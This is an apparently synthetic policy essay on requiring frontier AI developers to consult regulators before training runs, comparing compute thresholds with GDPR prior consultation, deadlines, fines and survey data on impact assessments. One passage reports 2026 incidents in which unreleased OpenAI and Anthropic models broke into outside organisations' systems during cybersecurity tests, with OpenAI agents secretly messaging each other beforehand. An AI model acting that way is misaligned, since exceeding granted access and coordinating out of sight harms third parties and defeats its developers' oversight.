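# Consulting regulators before large AI training runs: lessons from GDPR prior consultation

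## What is prior consultation, and why hold it before training?

Prior consultation is a legal duty to submit a plan to a regulator and receive its advice or objection before carrying the plan out. European data protection law has contained such a duty since May 2018, when the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) began to apply. Some laws and proposals would now have developers of the largest AI models go to a public authority similarly early, before they train a model rather than before they release it.

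Suppose a company is about to train such a model, using tens of thousands of specialised chips in a data centre for a single computation lasting two to six months. Under the proposal, the company must first send an authority a file describing its plans. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*, listed what such a file could include: the expected start and end dates, the amount of computation, the make-up of the training data, the model's expected abilities and the risks that come with them, the location and security of the computing cluster, the plan for monitoring the model during training, and the teams that will test it and how many weeks they will have. Belfield was writing about voluntary sharing, under commitments that sixteen companies made at the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, and argued that the burden would be small because companies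 already hold all of this information.

### Three kinds of duty

What happens after the company sends the file depends on whether the authority has to reply and whether the company may start before receiving a reply.

| Duty | Must the authority reply? | May the developer start before the reply? |
|---|---|---|
| Notification | No | Yes |
| Prior consultation | Yes, with advice or an objection | No, though the law may cap the wait |
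| Authorisation | Yes, with a decision | No, however long the decision takes |

Prior consultation and authorisation differ most clearly when the authority does not respond. A law can add a standstill to prior consultation, which is a period after filing during which the activity may not begin. If the developer has heard nothing by the end of that period, it may be free to go ahead at its own legal risk, depending on the wording of the law. Under authorisation, it would be unlawful to go ahead without a response.

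Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) sets out similar duties that governments could introduce in stages as AI systems become more capable. Companies would first notify the government of planned runs. Later, regulators would require a risk assessment before each run, structured as an argument that the run is acceptably safe, like those nuclear power plant operators already have to provide. Eventually, regulators might have to approve particular runs, as they do rocket launches and certain high-risk biological experiments. The second stage is close to prior consultation, but Belfield has independent assessors or auditors give the company feedback, so the authority would not necessarily have to take its own position.

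### How a training project unfolds

An AI model of this kind is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters or weights. Training adjusts them by exposing the model to data. Developers publish little about how they organise training. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) pieced together a typical timeline from limited public data and informal conversations with company employees.

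Three to twelve months before training starts, the company plans its infrastructure and has only a rough idea of the model's size. One to three months before, it settles the architecture (how the parameters fit together) and the amount of data. Two to six weeks before, it runs scaling experiments, training small versions of the model to check the design and predict how the full-size version will perform. In the last days, or at most the last two weeks, it fixes the configuration and commits the computing cluster. The large run itself, known as pre-training, then produces the model's general abilities.

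After that, the company does post-training, which is more targeted training, for instance on examples that human raters prefer or on tasks where the model is rewarded for success. Post-training has usually used much less computation than pre-training. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) puts fine-tuning at around 1% of pre-training computation in most cases, but cites estimates that post-training enhancements can improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training computation would. The share is growing, and Erben and colleagues put it at roughly 20% for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. The company then tests the model and uses it internally before any release, and some models are never released.

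This sequence may not last. Erben and colleagues warn that developers could move towards continuous training, in which they keep updating a model and training has no clear start date.

### Counting operations

A law usually identifies the runs it covers by their training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, compares compute to the distance a car has travelled, as opposed to its speed. In Heim and Koessler's example, one Nvidia A100 chip, rated at 312 trillion operations per second, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. Ten thousand of them at full speed would need a little over five weeks to reach 10^25 FLOP, the level above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. Real runs take longer because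 chips do not sustain their rated speed.

Compute is a suitable trigger for a duty that applies before training because developers know roughly how much they will use. Heim and Koessler estimated that renting the chips would cost about $7 million for a 10^25 FLOP run and about $70 million for a 10^26 FLOP run, amounts a developer would budget for in advance. Recital 112 of the AI Act (as published by the data protection firm DATUREX) similarly reasons that developers allocate compute upfront, so they can know before training ends that a model will exceed the threshold. The company that rents out the chips can also check the figure without seeing the model's design, and a high threshold exempts universities and small firms. Caputo (2025) adds that reliance on ever larger pre-training runs made frontier development fairly easy to follow from outside, since regulators could track who was buying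 the scarce chips and energy.

Compute is much more weakly linked to danger than to cost. Scaling laws describe how a model's prediction error (its "loss") falls steadily as compute rises, but lower loss translates unevenly into abilities. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, small versions of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, scored close to zero on addition and multiplication, and then performance jumped at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Abilities also translate unevenly into risk, which depends in part on who uses the model and how well society can defend itself. Heim and Koessler, who support compute thresholds, still call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk.

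A fixed threshold also becomes outdated as training methods improve. The same article cites research finding that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. If that rate held for three years, a run could match the performance of a run from three years earlier that used sixteen times as much compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points to distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs, as another way to do more with less training. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives the example of an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass, but perhaps only 10^24 in a model that reasons at length or tries many answers when someone uses it.

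Ansari still keeps the thresholds as a pre-screen, and Heim and Koessler want them only as a first filter, so they disagree less in practice than it seems. A filter may be enough for prior consultation, because the threshold only determines who has to file, and the authority then reviews everything else in the file. The filter would still miss a developer whose model reaches dangerous abilities below the threshold.

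### Why act before training

The main argument for an early duty is that some harms, most obviously theft, can occur before release. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) supports regulating development as well as deployment partly because someone can steal or leak a model before its developer deploys it. A thief with a copy of the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Developers therefore need to plan protection before training so that it is in place during the run. Belfield wrote that, as of September 2024, no company met the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND. A developer at that level could probably stop organised cybercriminals.

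The other two harms in this group are unsafe use inside the company and loss of control during development. Until recently, concern about them was mostly theoretical. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during internal cybersecurity tests. The European Commission sent both companies requests for information in October. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it asked about the number of incidents, where they affected the EU, and how the companies have since changed their risk assessment and security. By 6 December the Commission was still assessing the replies, and formal investigations could open that month or in January, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

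Incidents at both companies involved unreleased models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, mainly to an internal research model that the company did not intend to release, and to a lesser extent to GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) identifies the three models responsible for the company's three incidents as Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research test model.

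So harm before release is now documented, but it is much less clear whether a filing before training would have prevented it. At OpenAI the first signs appeared in May, during a training run, when agents that were supposed to work separately began leaving each other messages. A filing made before that run could not have reported them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes OpenAI's acknowledgment that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". A filing could have described the plan for isolating and monitoring the models. Anthropic traced its own incidents to a failure in that area, a misunderstanding with an outside testing partner that left internet access open. But neither Anthropic nor the partner had noticed the mistake, and only an unusually thorough regulator would find it in a plan.

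The incidents also show that when legal duties depend on release, it can be unclear whether they apply to events in the lab. The AI Act exempts research activities, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports doubt about whether it covers models that escape from a testing environment. Stanciuc writes that people familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment, though legal experts have questioned that reading.

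A second argument for consulting before training is that stopping gets harder as spending mounts. Erben and colleagues describe notice on the first day of training as "late for prevention" because the company has by then committed significant resources. Belfield expected frontier runs to cost billions of dollars and then tens of billions. A regulator who objects in the third month of such a run is asking the company to write off what it has spent, while the same objection a few weeks before the start might cause a delay and a change of plan. Earlier consultation reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because the company reserves its chips well before the run begins and loses money every week they stand idle. Companies can still postpone runs, at least under pressure, as OpenAI did with frontier training runs after the Hugging Face breach.

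Early notice also has a more modest use. Outside testers can reserve staff if they know when a model will be ready, and governments can prepare their cyber defences, as Belfield points out. Notification alone would make this possible, even if the authority had no duty to reply.

### The objection that there is nothing to test

Before training, there is no model, so nobody can measure how well it hacks or check whether it follows instructions, and the developer's forecast may be wrong. Erben and colleagues favour early notice but concede that the information available at that point may have limited value for assessing risk.

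The rival option is to test the finished model and use the results to decide whether the company may release it. Belfield calls this "release gate" regulation: if the tests do not show that the model is acceptably safe, the regulator can demand more tests, safeguards or training. *Certified Safe* (2024) cites US Senate testimony calling for checks before deployment, in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, backed licensing with risk assessments and RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, called for security guarantees.

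Testing before release clearly provides better evidence, since a regulator learns more from a week with the model than from any forecast. But the tests come too late to prevent theft during training, and they carry their own risks, as the break-ins of 2026 happened during evaluations of this kind. The two approaches can also coexist. *Frontier AI Regulation* suggests that a licence to develop could complement a licence to deploy, and the conditions it proposes for development include protection against theft, a register of safety incidents and a risk assessment before each new run. These conditions concern the company and its plans, which exist before the model does. It is harder to say how much an authority can learn from them, and AI regulators have little experience with this.

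### What the GDPR can and cannot show

Data protection authorities across Europe have had years to practise judging projects on paper. Under the GDPR, an organisation that plans a high-risk use of personal data must first write an impact assessment. If the assessment finds that a high risk remains even with the planned safeguards, the organisation must consult its data protection authority before it begins. Both the GDPR and AI regulation also need a way to choose whom to cover. Heim and Koessler note that processing data "on a large scale" can trigger an impact assessment, much as a large amount of compute can trigger scrutiny of a model.

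The comparison has limits because the GDPR applies to a vast range of organisations, including hospitals, councils, employers and small businesses, and most are far smaller than an AI developer. Belfield counts five to ten companies that matter at the frontier, each able to do one or two frontier runs a year, which implies five to twenty filings annually. An AI authority could give each filing far more attention than a data protection authority can give a typical case. It would also face filers with much more money and technical knowledge than its own staff.

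The trigger also differs, because the GDPR requires consultation when an organisation itself judges that a high risk remains, whereas a compute threshold is a number. A number is harder to dispute, but developers can still evade the threshold because they measure their own compute use. An open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk, objects that the AI Act's most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and calls for the capacity to verify figures such as compute use.

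GDPR prior consultation differs most from frontier AI regulation in the harms it addresses. Data protection authorities weigh risks to individuals' rights, such as unlawful surveillance or the exposure of medical records. These harms can be grave, but an authority can often limit further damage by ordering the processing to stop. Frontier AI regulation aims to prevent large-scale harm to people who may have no dealings with the developer, and no order can recall stolen model weights. The GDPR's record is therefore better evidence of how organisations and regulators behave when the law requires them to talk in advance than of whether any regulator can recognise a catastrophic risk in a plan.

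## How does prior consultation work under the GDPR?

Under the GDPR, an organisation that wants to use personal data reviews the risks itself, and must consult the regulator beforehand only if the review finds a high risk that it cannot sufficiently reduce. The law calls the organisation the controller, meaning whoever decides why and how to process personal data. Processing covers almost anything done with personal data, including collecting, combining and deleting them.

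Articles 35 and 36 of the GDPR (*Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2016) set out the procedure. Article 35 covers the impact assessment, and Article 36 covers the consultation.

### Does the project need an assessment?

The controller starts with a screening question: is the planned processing likely to result in a high risk to people's rights and freedoms? In three cases the answer is always yes:

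- automated evaluation of people, if it is systematic and extensive and leads to decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, as credit scoring can
- large-scale processing of sensitive data, such as health records or criminal convictions
- large-scale, systematic monitoring of public places, for instance with cameras

Each national authority must also publish a list of other kinds of processing that need an assessment, and it may publish a list of kinds that do not. As a result, the same project can need an assessment in one country but not in another.

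Outside the listed cases, controllers have to judge for themselves. In 2017 the national authorities issued joint guidelines that list nine warning signs, including new technology, vulnerable people and the combining of datasets, and normally treat two signs as enough. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), through which the authorities coordinate, later endorsed the guidelines. Kloza, Drechsler and colleagues (2026), in *If it ain't broke, don't fix it*, a collection of proposals for amending the GDPR, complained that the board had not yet updated them.

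Not every project needs its own assessment. One assessment can cover several similar operations that carry similar risks. A public body can usually skip the assessment if a specific law governs the processing and the legislature already assessed the impact when it passed that law.

### What goes into the assessment

Article 35 requires a data protection impact assessment to have at least four parts. First, the controller describes the planned processing and its purposes. Second, it assesses whether the processing is necessary and proportionate, including whether less data or a less intrusive method would do. Third, it assesses the risks to the people concerned. Fourth, it sets out the measures that will address those risks.

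The controller must ask its data protection officer for advice, if it has one. Where appropriate, it should also ask the people affected, or their representatives, what they think of the plan.

The GDPR does not define risk. Kloza and colleagues would add a definition that combines the likelihood of harm with its severity, partly because controllers confuse risks to people with risks to their own IT security or legal position. In most assessment methods, the controller already rates likelihood and severity on a scale, often low, medium and high, and combines the two ratings into a risk level.

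Safeguards then lower the estimated level of risk. They can be technical, such as encryption, or organisational, such as having a person check each automated decision. The controller rates every risk again, taking the safeguards into account, and the remaining risk is called the residual risk.

### When the controller has to consult

Article 36 requires consultation when the assessment finds that the risk would be high "in the absence of measures" to reduce it. Taken literally, this means the risk before safeguards, so nearly every project that needs an assessment would have to go to the authority, since a likely high risk is the reason for doing the assessment.

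Recital 94, part of the explanatory preamble to the GDPR, supports a narrower reading. Under this recital, a controller consults the regulator if it believes it cannot mitigate the risk by reasonable means, given the available technology and the cost. Likewise, the 2017 guidelines call for consultation when the risk is still high after mitigation. Recitals are not binding in the way articles are, but authorities apply the narrower reading.

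The duty to consult also depends on the controller's own risk assessment. An organisation that rates its residual risk as medium has no duty to consult, and the authority may never learn that the project exists. The authority can still disagree with the assessment later and fine the organisation. Rijo (2026) reports in *DPIA* that FC Barcelona was fined under Article 35 even though its assessment had rated 14 of 17 risks as low.

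### The file and the clock

A controller that does consult must send the authority:

- the division of responsibilities, if several organisations take part in the processing
- the purposes and means of the planned processing
- the safeguards that protect people's rights
- the contact details of the data protection officer, if there is one
- the full impact assessment
- any other information that the authority requests

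The authority then has up to eight weeks from receiving the request to respond. If the processing is complex, it can take another six, but it must tell the controller within one month of receiving the request and give its reasons. The authority can also pause the deadline while it waits for information it has asked for. Without a pause, the maximum is fourteen weeks. Article 36 sets no limit on how long pauses can last, so an incomplete file can delay a project for months.

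Kloza and colleagues propose a single deadline of three months, which the authority would have to shorten in urgent cases. That is close to the current maximum, so controllers would benefit mainly from knowing the deadline from the start, although the authority could still pause the review period.

The authority must give the controller written advice only if it believes that the processing would infringe the GDPR, in particular because the controller has not identified or reduced the risk well enough. If the authority finds nothing wrong, the GDPR does not expressly require it to reply.

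### Advice, bans and fines

Written advice is the mildest response. The authority can also use any of its powers under Article 58 during the consultation. It can demand documents, inspect premises, warn the controller that the plan is likely to break the law, or order changes. It can limit the processing or ban it, temporarily or permanently.

The authority's advice gives the controller little security, because the GDPR does not bind the authority to it. Kloza and colleagues propose making the advice binding on the authority but not on the controller. A controller that followed the advice would face no penalty if the authority later changed its mind. They expect this to encourage organisations to consult. Their reasoning seems sound, since at present a controller that consults draws attention to its riskiest project and gets no firm assurance in return.

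Under Article 83, a controller that fails to consult can be fined up to €10 million or, for a company, 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies to failing to carry out a required assessment. If the controller defies an order such as a ban, the maximum doubles to €20 million or 4%. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the two maximums would be €200 million and €400 million. Each member state decides whether, and how far, its public bodies can be fined.

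### What silence means

If the deadline passes without a reply, the controller has neither an approval nor a refusal. Under Recital 94, the authority should respond in time, but it can still intervene later if it doesn't, including by prohibiting the processing. The controller can start after the deadline if the processing is otherwise lawful, but it risks a later objection. It also can't tell whether the authority was satisfied or just didn't review the file.

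The GDPR is less clear on whether processing may begin before the deadline. Article 36 requires the controller to consult "prior to processing", but does not expressly require it to wait after filing. A controller might argue that filing counts as consulting, and that it can begin processing the next day.

This argument is weak. The authority's advice concerns "intended processing", and a period of eight to fourteen weeks would make little sense if the project could already be running. The better reading is that the controller must wait for the reply or for the end of the period, including any extension and pauses. A controller that starts in week three risks a ban and a fine for not consulting properly. This is an inference from the article's wording and purpose, so a legislator who wants a standstill for AI training would be wise to write one into the law.

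Article 36(5) lets member states go further and require controllers to get the regulator's authorisation before processing personal data for tasks in the public interest, including social protection and public health. In those cases, the controller can't begin just because the regulator has missed its deadline. Kloza and colleagues want to repeal this option because it leads to different rules in different countries.

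### An example: a hospital's triage tool

Suppose a public hospital wants to use an AI tool that ranks emergency patients by urgency, based on their symptoms and medical records. The hospital plans to launch the tool on 1 September 2026, in a country that does not require authorisation.

In March the hospital screens the project. The tool will process health data on a large scale, so an assessment is mandatory. The hospital describes the tool and the flow of data, then asks whether the tool needs complete medical records or only recent ones, and whether it improves on the nurses' existing method.

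The most serious risk is that the tool ranks a very ill patient too low, so the patient waits too long. Under the original plan, a nurse confirms each ranking, and the hospital rates the likelihood of harm as medium and the severity as very high. It then adds a second check for every patient with a low ranking, which reduces the likelihood to low. The severity stays very high because a patient could still die. The hospital also has little evidence of how the tool performs for patients with no previous records. It concludes that the residual risk is high and consults the authority.

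| Date in 2026 | Event | Authority's deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 4 May | The authority receives the file | 29 June |
| 18 May | It requests test results for patients without records, and the clock stops | Open |
| 29 May | It announces a six-week extension because the tool is complex | Open |
| 8 June | The hospital sends the results, and the clock restarts | 31 August |
| 24 August | The authority sends written advice | Met |

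The authority writes that the hospital has not done enough about patients without records. It advises the hospital to exclude them at first, and to run the tool alongside normal triage for three months before any nurse relies on it. The hospital changes the plan, updates its assessment and starts the trial.

If the hospital had ignored the advice and launched the original version, the authority could have banned it. If the authority had sent nothing by 31 August, the hospital could have launched on 1 September as planned, but the authority could still have stopped the tool in October. After launch, the hospital would have to review its assessment if the risk changed, for example because the supplier replaced the underlying model.

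### The older rules

Before the GDPR, controllers had to tell regulators about far more of their activities. Directive 95/46, the EU's data protection law from 1995, generally required them to notify the authority of automated processing, although member states could grant exemptions. It also provided for "prior checking", in which the authority examined processing that posed specific risks before it began.

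The GDPR dropped the general duty to notify regulators of data processing. Recital 89, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Recital 89 UK GDPR*, says the duty created administrative and financial burdens and "did not in all cases contribute to improving the protection of personal data". Its replacement was meant to focus on processing likely to pose a high risk. Anyone designing a notice duty for AI training must also choose how many projects to cover, though a high compute threshold would produce only a handful of filings.

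The EU's own institutions had a separate system under *Regulation (EC) No 45/2001 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2000), which applied until December 2018. Article 27 required the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the data protection authority for those institutions, to check risky processing in advance. It named four categories:

- data on health, suspected offences, convictions or security measures
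- evaluations of a person's ability, efficiency or conduct
- links between datasets collected for different purposes, where no law provided for them
- processing meant to exclude people from a right, benefit or contract

An institution with a project in one of these categories had to file even if it considered its safeguards excellent, much as a developer above a compute threshold would have to.

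The EDPS had two months to give an opinion and could extend this by up to two more. As under the GDPR, this period could be paused while the EDPS waited for information. Unlike under the GDPR, an opinion that did not arrive in time was "deemed to be favourable".

| Rule | Time to respond | If no response arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation 45/2001, Article 27 | Two months, plus up to two | The opinion counts as favourable |
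| GDPR, Article 36 | Eight weeks, plus up to six | No approval, and the authority keeps its powers |
| National authorisation under Article 36(5) | Depends on national law | In principle, the controller still may not start |
| Proposal by Kloza and colleagues | Three months | The controller can go to court |

Deemed approval, where a regulator's silence counts as approval, gives the applicant certainty, but it lets projects through that an overloaded regulator never examined. The GDPR avoids this by not treating silence as approval, which leaves the controller uncertain. That is a reasonable compromise for processing that a later order can stop. It is less suited to an activity whose worst effects are irreversible, because the power to intervene later is much less useful.

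### The 2026 template and the Digital Omnibus

On 10 March 2026 the EDPB adopted a common template for impact assessments and opened it to public consultation. The explanatory document, the EDPB's *Template for Data Protection Impact Assessment* (2026), asks for the planned launch date and for formal approval by a senior official. The controller also has to state whether each safeguard is planned, partly in place or fully working. That should make it harder to lower a risk rating by citing measures that are only planned.

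The template ends with four possible decisions: abandon the project, consult the authority, proceed as planned, or proceed once certain conditions are met. The EDPB also notes that a risk may be unacceptable because its consequences would be extremely serious, however unlikely. The hospital in the example could have relied on this. The template does not change the duty to consult, and controllers can keep using their own method to assess risk.

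In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. It would amend the GDPR to require the EDPB to draw up EU-wide lists of processing that does and does not need an assessment, along with a template and a methodology, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. The EDPB and the EDPS welcomed common rules but wanted the board to approve the lists and templates as well as prepare them, the legal news site Lexgo reports.

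Changes to these lists would also affect prior consultation, because a project that needs no assessment never reaches consultation under Article 36. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, warns that wider exemptions could reduce the role of consultation and leave more of the risk assessment to controllers. The effect would be small if the lists exempted only a few kinds of routine processing, but exempting a broad class of AI projects would remove cases that authorities most need to see.

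None of this is law yet, so Articles 35 and 36 still apply in their current form. National leaders had called for agreement on the package by the end of 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). The Council, which represents the member states' governments, settled its negotiating position on 21 October, according to its *Digital rulebook* (2026). The European Parliament has not settled its own. In its *Ranking* (2026), the privacy group noyb counted more than 1,000 proposed amendments on data protection and online privacy. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects Parliament's position in February 2027. Negotiations between the two institutions can begin only after that.

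## How often do organisations consult, and how good are their assessments?

Organisations rarely consult data protection authorities before starting a risky project. Their impact assessments are also often weak on how much risk remains for the people affected, which decides whether they have to consult. Most of the evidence comes from one website's inquiry to national authorities and two surveys of the EU's own institutions.

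### Requests to national authorities

In 2020 GDPR.pl, a Polish website about data protection, asked authorities across Europe how many requests for prior consultation they had received. Osiej and Czarnecki (2020) published the replies in *The requests for prior consultation* that October, a little over two years after the GDPR began to apply. They also gave the number of fines for most of the same countries.

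| Country | Requests for prior consultation | Fines |
|---|---|---|
| Finland | 90 | 5 |
| Croatia | 35 | Not given |
| Sweden | 30 | Not given |
| United Kingdom | 10 | 3 |
| Latvia | 5 | 2 |
| Iceland | 5 | 2 |
| Germany | 1 | 26 |
| Poland | No valid request | 9 |

In total, these countries reported 176 requests, and their combined population is more than 200 million. Population size explains little of the variation. Germany has about fifteen times as many people as Finland but reported only one request, while Iceland, with fewer than 400,000 people, reported five.

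The ranking is less reliable than the finding that numbers are low overall. Osiej and Czarnecki could only use the replies they received, and the authorities may have counted different things. The Polish authority received its first request in October 2018 but declined to advise, because the file had an incorrect power of attorney and lacked required information. It also received a few letters titled "request for prior consultation" that only asked how the law applied to a particular situation. Poland counted none of these, but a less strict authority might have counted them all. Germany has separate authorities in its federal states, and Osiej and Czarnecki don't say how many of them the German figure covers.

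Differences between the national lists of processing that needs an assessment may also have affected the counts. Rijo notes that in September 2018 the EDPB issued 22 opinions on draft lists, asking some authorities to add kinds of processing and others to remove some. A longer list leads to more assessments, and so more chances of finding a high residual risk.

A more basic problem is that nobody knows how many projects should have led to a consultation, so we can't calculate a compliance rate from the counts. It is hard to believe that one request was the right number for Germany, which has so many hospitals, insurers and large employers, though it is possible in principle.

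Later evidence also suggests that consultation is rare, though it doesn't include counts. Between June 2022 and June 2023, the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) interviewed 70 staff at data protection authorities in all 27 member states. The staff reported "very few requests for prior consultation" and a low number of impact assessments. So the low figures from 2020 probably weren't just due to a slow start.

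### The assessments behind decisions not to consult

The evidence is more detailed for the EU's own institutions, because the regulator they consult, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), has read their assessments. Since December 2018 these institutions have followed Regulation 2018/1725, whose rules on assessment and consultation closely match the GDPR's.

In its 2024 survey, the EDPS sent a questionnaire to 72 EU bodies and asked each for its two most recent assessments in which it had decided not to consult, or ten from the Commission, the Parliament and the Council's secretariat. It received 79 assessments out of a possible 168. *EDPS DPIA Survey 2024* (García Sánchez, 2024) presents the results.

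| What the EDPS found | Assessments, out of 79 |
|---|---|
| No adequate assessment of the risks to people's rights and freedoms | 37 |
| Legal minimum content missing | 15 |
| Some record of the data protection officer's input | 45 |
| A record of the officer's advice on whether to consult the EDPS | 26 |
| A record of consulting representatives of the people affected | 3 |

The 37 inadequate assessments, almost half the total, failed in several ways. Some assessed a different kind of risk, and many focused too much on information security, which deals with threats such as hacking and data loss. A project can harm people even when its computers are secure, for instance if it works as planned but treats them unfairly.

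Many bodies gave risks numerical scores without explaining how they had arrived at them. Some ignored risks they had already identified. García Sánchez found no structural problem with how the bodies recognised risks at the screening stage. But they often failed to carry these insights over to the full assessment, in many cases because the template had no place for them.

Nine bodies produced the 15 assessments that lacked the minimum content. Most often, these bodies considered whether the project needed the data but not proportionality, which is whether the benefits justify the effect on people's rights.

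The EDPS counted 242 assessments since 2018 across all 72 bodies. Three bodies had each done more than twenty, while 41 had done one or none. Thirty-one of those 41 said they had never done an assessment, or had none that the request covered.

These results are limited because the EDPS judged documents without inspecting the projects behind them. The survey also covered only administrative data. According to the EDPS, it left out police and criminal justice work at Europol, Eurojust and the European Public Prosecutor's Office, where a mistake could be especially serious for the people concerned.

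### What changed after 2020

The EDPS had much less to examine in its first survey, in early 2020. It received replies from 40 bodies and 17 finished assessments, which ran from five to 55 pages (EDPS, 2020). Only four of 39 bodies had completed more than two assessments.

García Sánchez's comparison of those 17 with the later 242 overstates the growth. The 17 were the finished assessments that bodies had sent in, and the EDPS had asked for no more than two from each. When bodies listed what had triggered their assessments, they named sensitive data 26 times, so they must have carried out or begun more than 17. Some of the shortage was also temporary, because bodies had two years before they needed a new assessment for a project the EDPS had already cleared under the old prior-checking system.

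The quality problems have lasted longer. In 2020 the EDPS reviewed several assessments of security cameras at buildings on possible demonstration routes. Almost none mentioned that the cameras might discourage people from protesting, although EDPS guidance used this example. One data protection officer told the EDPS that colleagues justified projects by business needs and saw data processing as "something ethereal that has no direct impact" on people's lives.

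The EDPS's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes progress since then in how institutions understand and use assessments. It still lists problems with the depth of the risk analysis, the description of safeguards and the use of assessments in decisions. After four years of practice, institutions had produced many more assessments but had not fixed the risk analysis, which determines whether they must consult.

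### How a low rating ends the duty

The organisation that rates the residual risk usually wants the project to go ahead, and it doesn't have to consult if it rates the risk below high. Several EU bodies told the EDPS that they had never consulted it because their safeguards had always reduced the risks to an acceptable level. The EDPS had said in its guidance that it did not expect many consultations, but according to García Sánchez, it was expecting "definitely more than the ones received".

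A small difference in judgement can determine whether an organisation consults the regulator. The hospital in the earlier example rated the residual risk of its triage tool as "high". Another hospital with the same tool and evidence might have rated it "medium". It could then have launched the tool without consulting the regulator, and its paperwork would have looked just as complete.

When a controller overstates a risk, it consults the authority, which can reply that the plan is fine. But a controller that understates a risk doesn't consult, so its mistake stays hidden unless something goes wrong or an inspector happens to look. Over time, the authority learns much more about cautious organisations than about careless ones.

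The bodies that produced the 37 inadequate assessments had all decided not to consult the EDPS. But a body that has not properly assessed the risks to people cannot judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Some of the projects were probably harmless, and a better assessment would have led to the same decision, but neither the bodies nor the EDPS could tell from the assessments which projects these were.

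Later checks could deter controllers from rating their risks too low, as the fine against FC Barcelona was presumably meant to do, but only if controllers expect to be checked. Some staff FRA interviewed said their authority lacked the resources to open investigations on its own initiative, and many authorities put complaints first because the law requires them to handle every one. The EDPS carried out six audits or visits in 2025. If an organisation rates its risk too low, there is therefore a good chance that no regulator will ever read its assessment.

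### Other explanations for the low numbers

Low numbers could also mean that the law is working as intended, and that most controllers add safeguards until they no longer need to consult, or drop the plan. The Polish authority told GDPR.pl that consultation is for exceptional situations, in which a controller cannot find any adequate way to reduce the risk. Some controllers surely do add safeguards or drop plans, but the number of consultations doesn't show how many.

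The EDPS survey gives only limited support to this explanation. In two assessments the section on dealing with risks took up less than a page, and another referred to "possible measures" without naming any. García Sánchez also had to remind bodies to match safeguards to the risks they had identified and not just copy their suppliers' documents. The bodies had relied on these assessments when they decided against consulting, though poorly documented safeguards can still be good. The EDPB's 2026 draft template would make it harder to be vague about safeguards, since controllers would link each risk to specific ones, as Mondaq's *EDPB publishes draft DPIA template for public consultation* explains.

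Some bodies had consulted the EDPS informally. This is easy for EU institutions because their data protection officers meet the EDPS twice a year, and a phone call can settle a simple question faster than a formal consultation. The counts therefore understate how much the regulator hears from organisations. But informal contact is a poor substitute for formal consultation, because the organisation chooses what to mention and the authority has no deadline for a written answer.

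Two bodies had not consulted separately because they relied on assessments by other EU bodies. In November 2025, the European Central Bank (ECB) asked the EDPS a related question: whether one authority could consult on behalf of all those that jointly supervise banks. The EDPS answered that the ECB must consult it whenever the conditions are met, even if a national authority has already consulted its own regulator. Without such a rule, each partner in a joint project could assume that another had consulted.

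Confusion about the procedure clearly played a part in Poland, where the few people who wrote to the authority were mostly asking a legal question. Regulators' staff interviewed by FRA suspected a deeper problem, that controllers may know risks exist without fully understanding what they involve or how to prevent them. They found this especially striking with AI systems. As employees of regulators, they would naturally look for the fault among controllers. Osiej and Czarnecki leave open whether the Polish authority was also to blame for not explaining and encouraging consultation.

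Osiej and Czarnecki also report, from their own practice in Poland, that managers avoided the authority because they feared its reaction and its growing use of fines. They argue that this fear is mistaken, because the authority's opinion is binding and so in effect removes the risk of a later finding against the controller. But Kloza and colleagues pointed out that the GDPR does not bind an authority to its advice, so the managers had better reasons for caution than Osiej and Czarnecki allow.

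It is harder to show that this fear explains the differences between countries. Finland had few fines and many requests, while Germany had many fines and one request, which fits the theory. Osiej and Czarnecki see a relationship in several countries but concede that they have too little data to establish cause and effect. There are several reasons to agree with them:

- They give no number of fines for Croatia and Sweden, which came second and third for requests.
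- Latvia had fewer fines than Finland but only five requests, so few fines do not reliably go with many consultations.
- The influence could run the other way, as they note themselves. Controllers that consult may fix their problems early and so avoid fines.
- An authority that prefers advice to punishment would probably receive more requests and impose fewer fines, even if no controller were afraid of it.
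- The fines and the requests built up over the same period, so the totals cannot show which came first.

The total value of fines also does not show whether fines affect the number of consultation requests. Finland's total was low, at €200,000, but the United Kingdom and Norway did not fit the pattern. A better test would compare requests in one country before and after a large fine with requests over the same period in a similar country that had no such fine.

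EU bodies did not mention fear of fines among the reasons they gave the EDPS, but this is weak evidence that fear plays no part, since few organisations would admit it to the regulator that can fine them. The residual-risk explanation is better supported, because it follows from the wording of the rule and the bodies gave it themselves. Fear may well contribute too, by giving a controller one more reason to rate a risk "medium" rather than "high".

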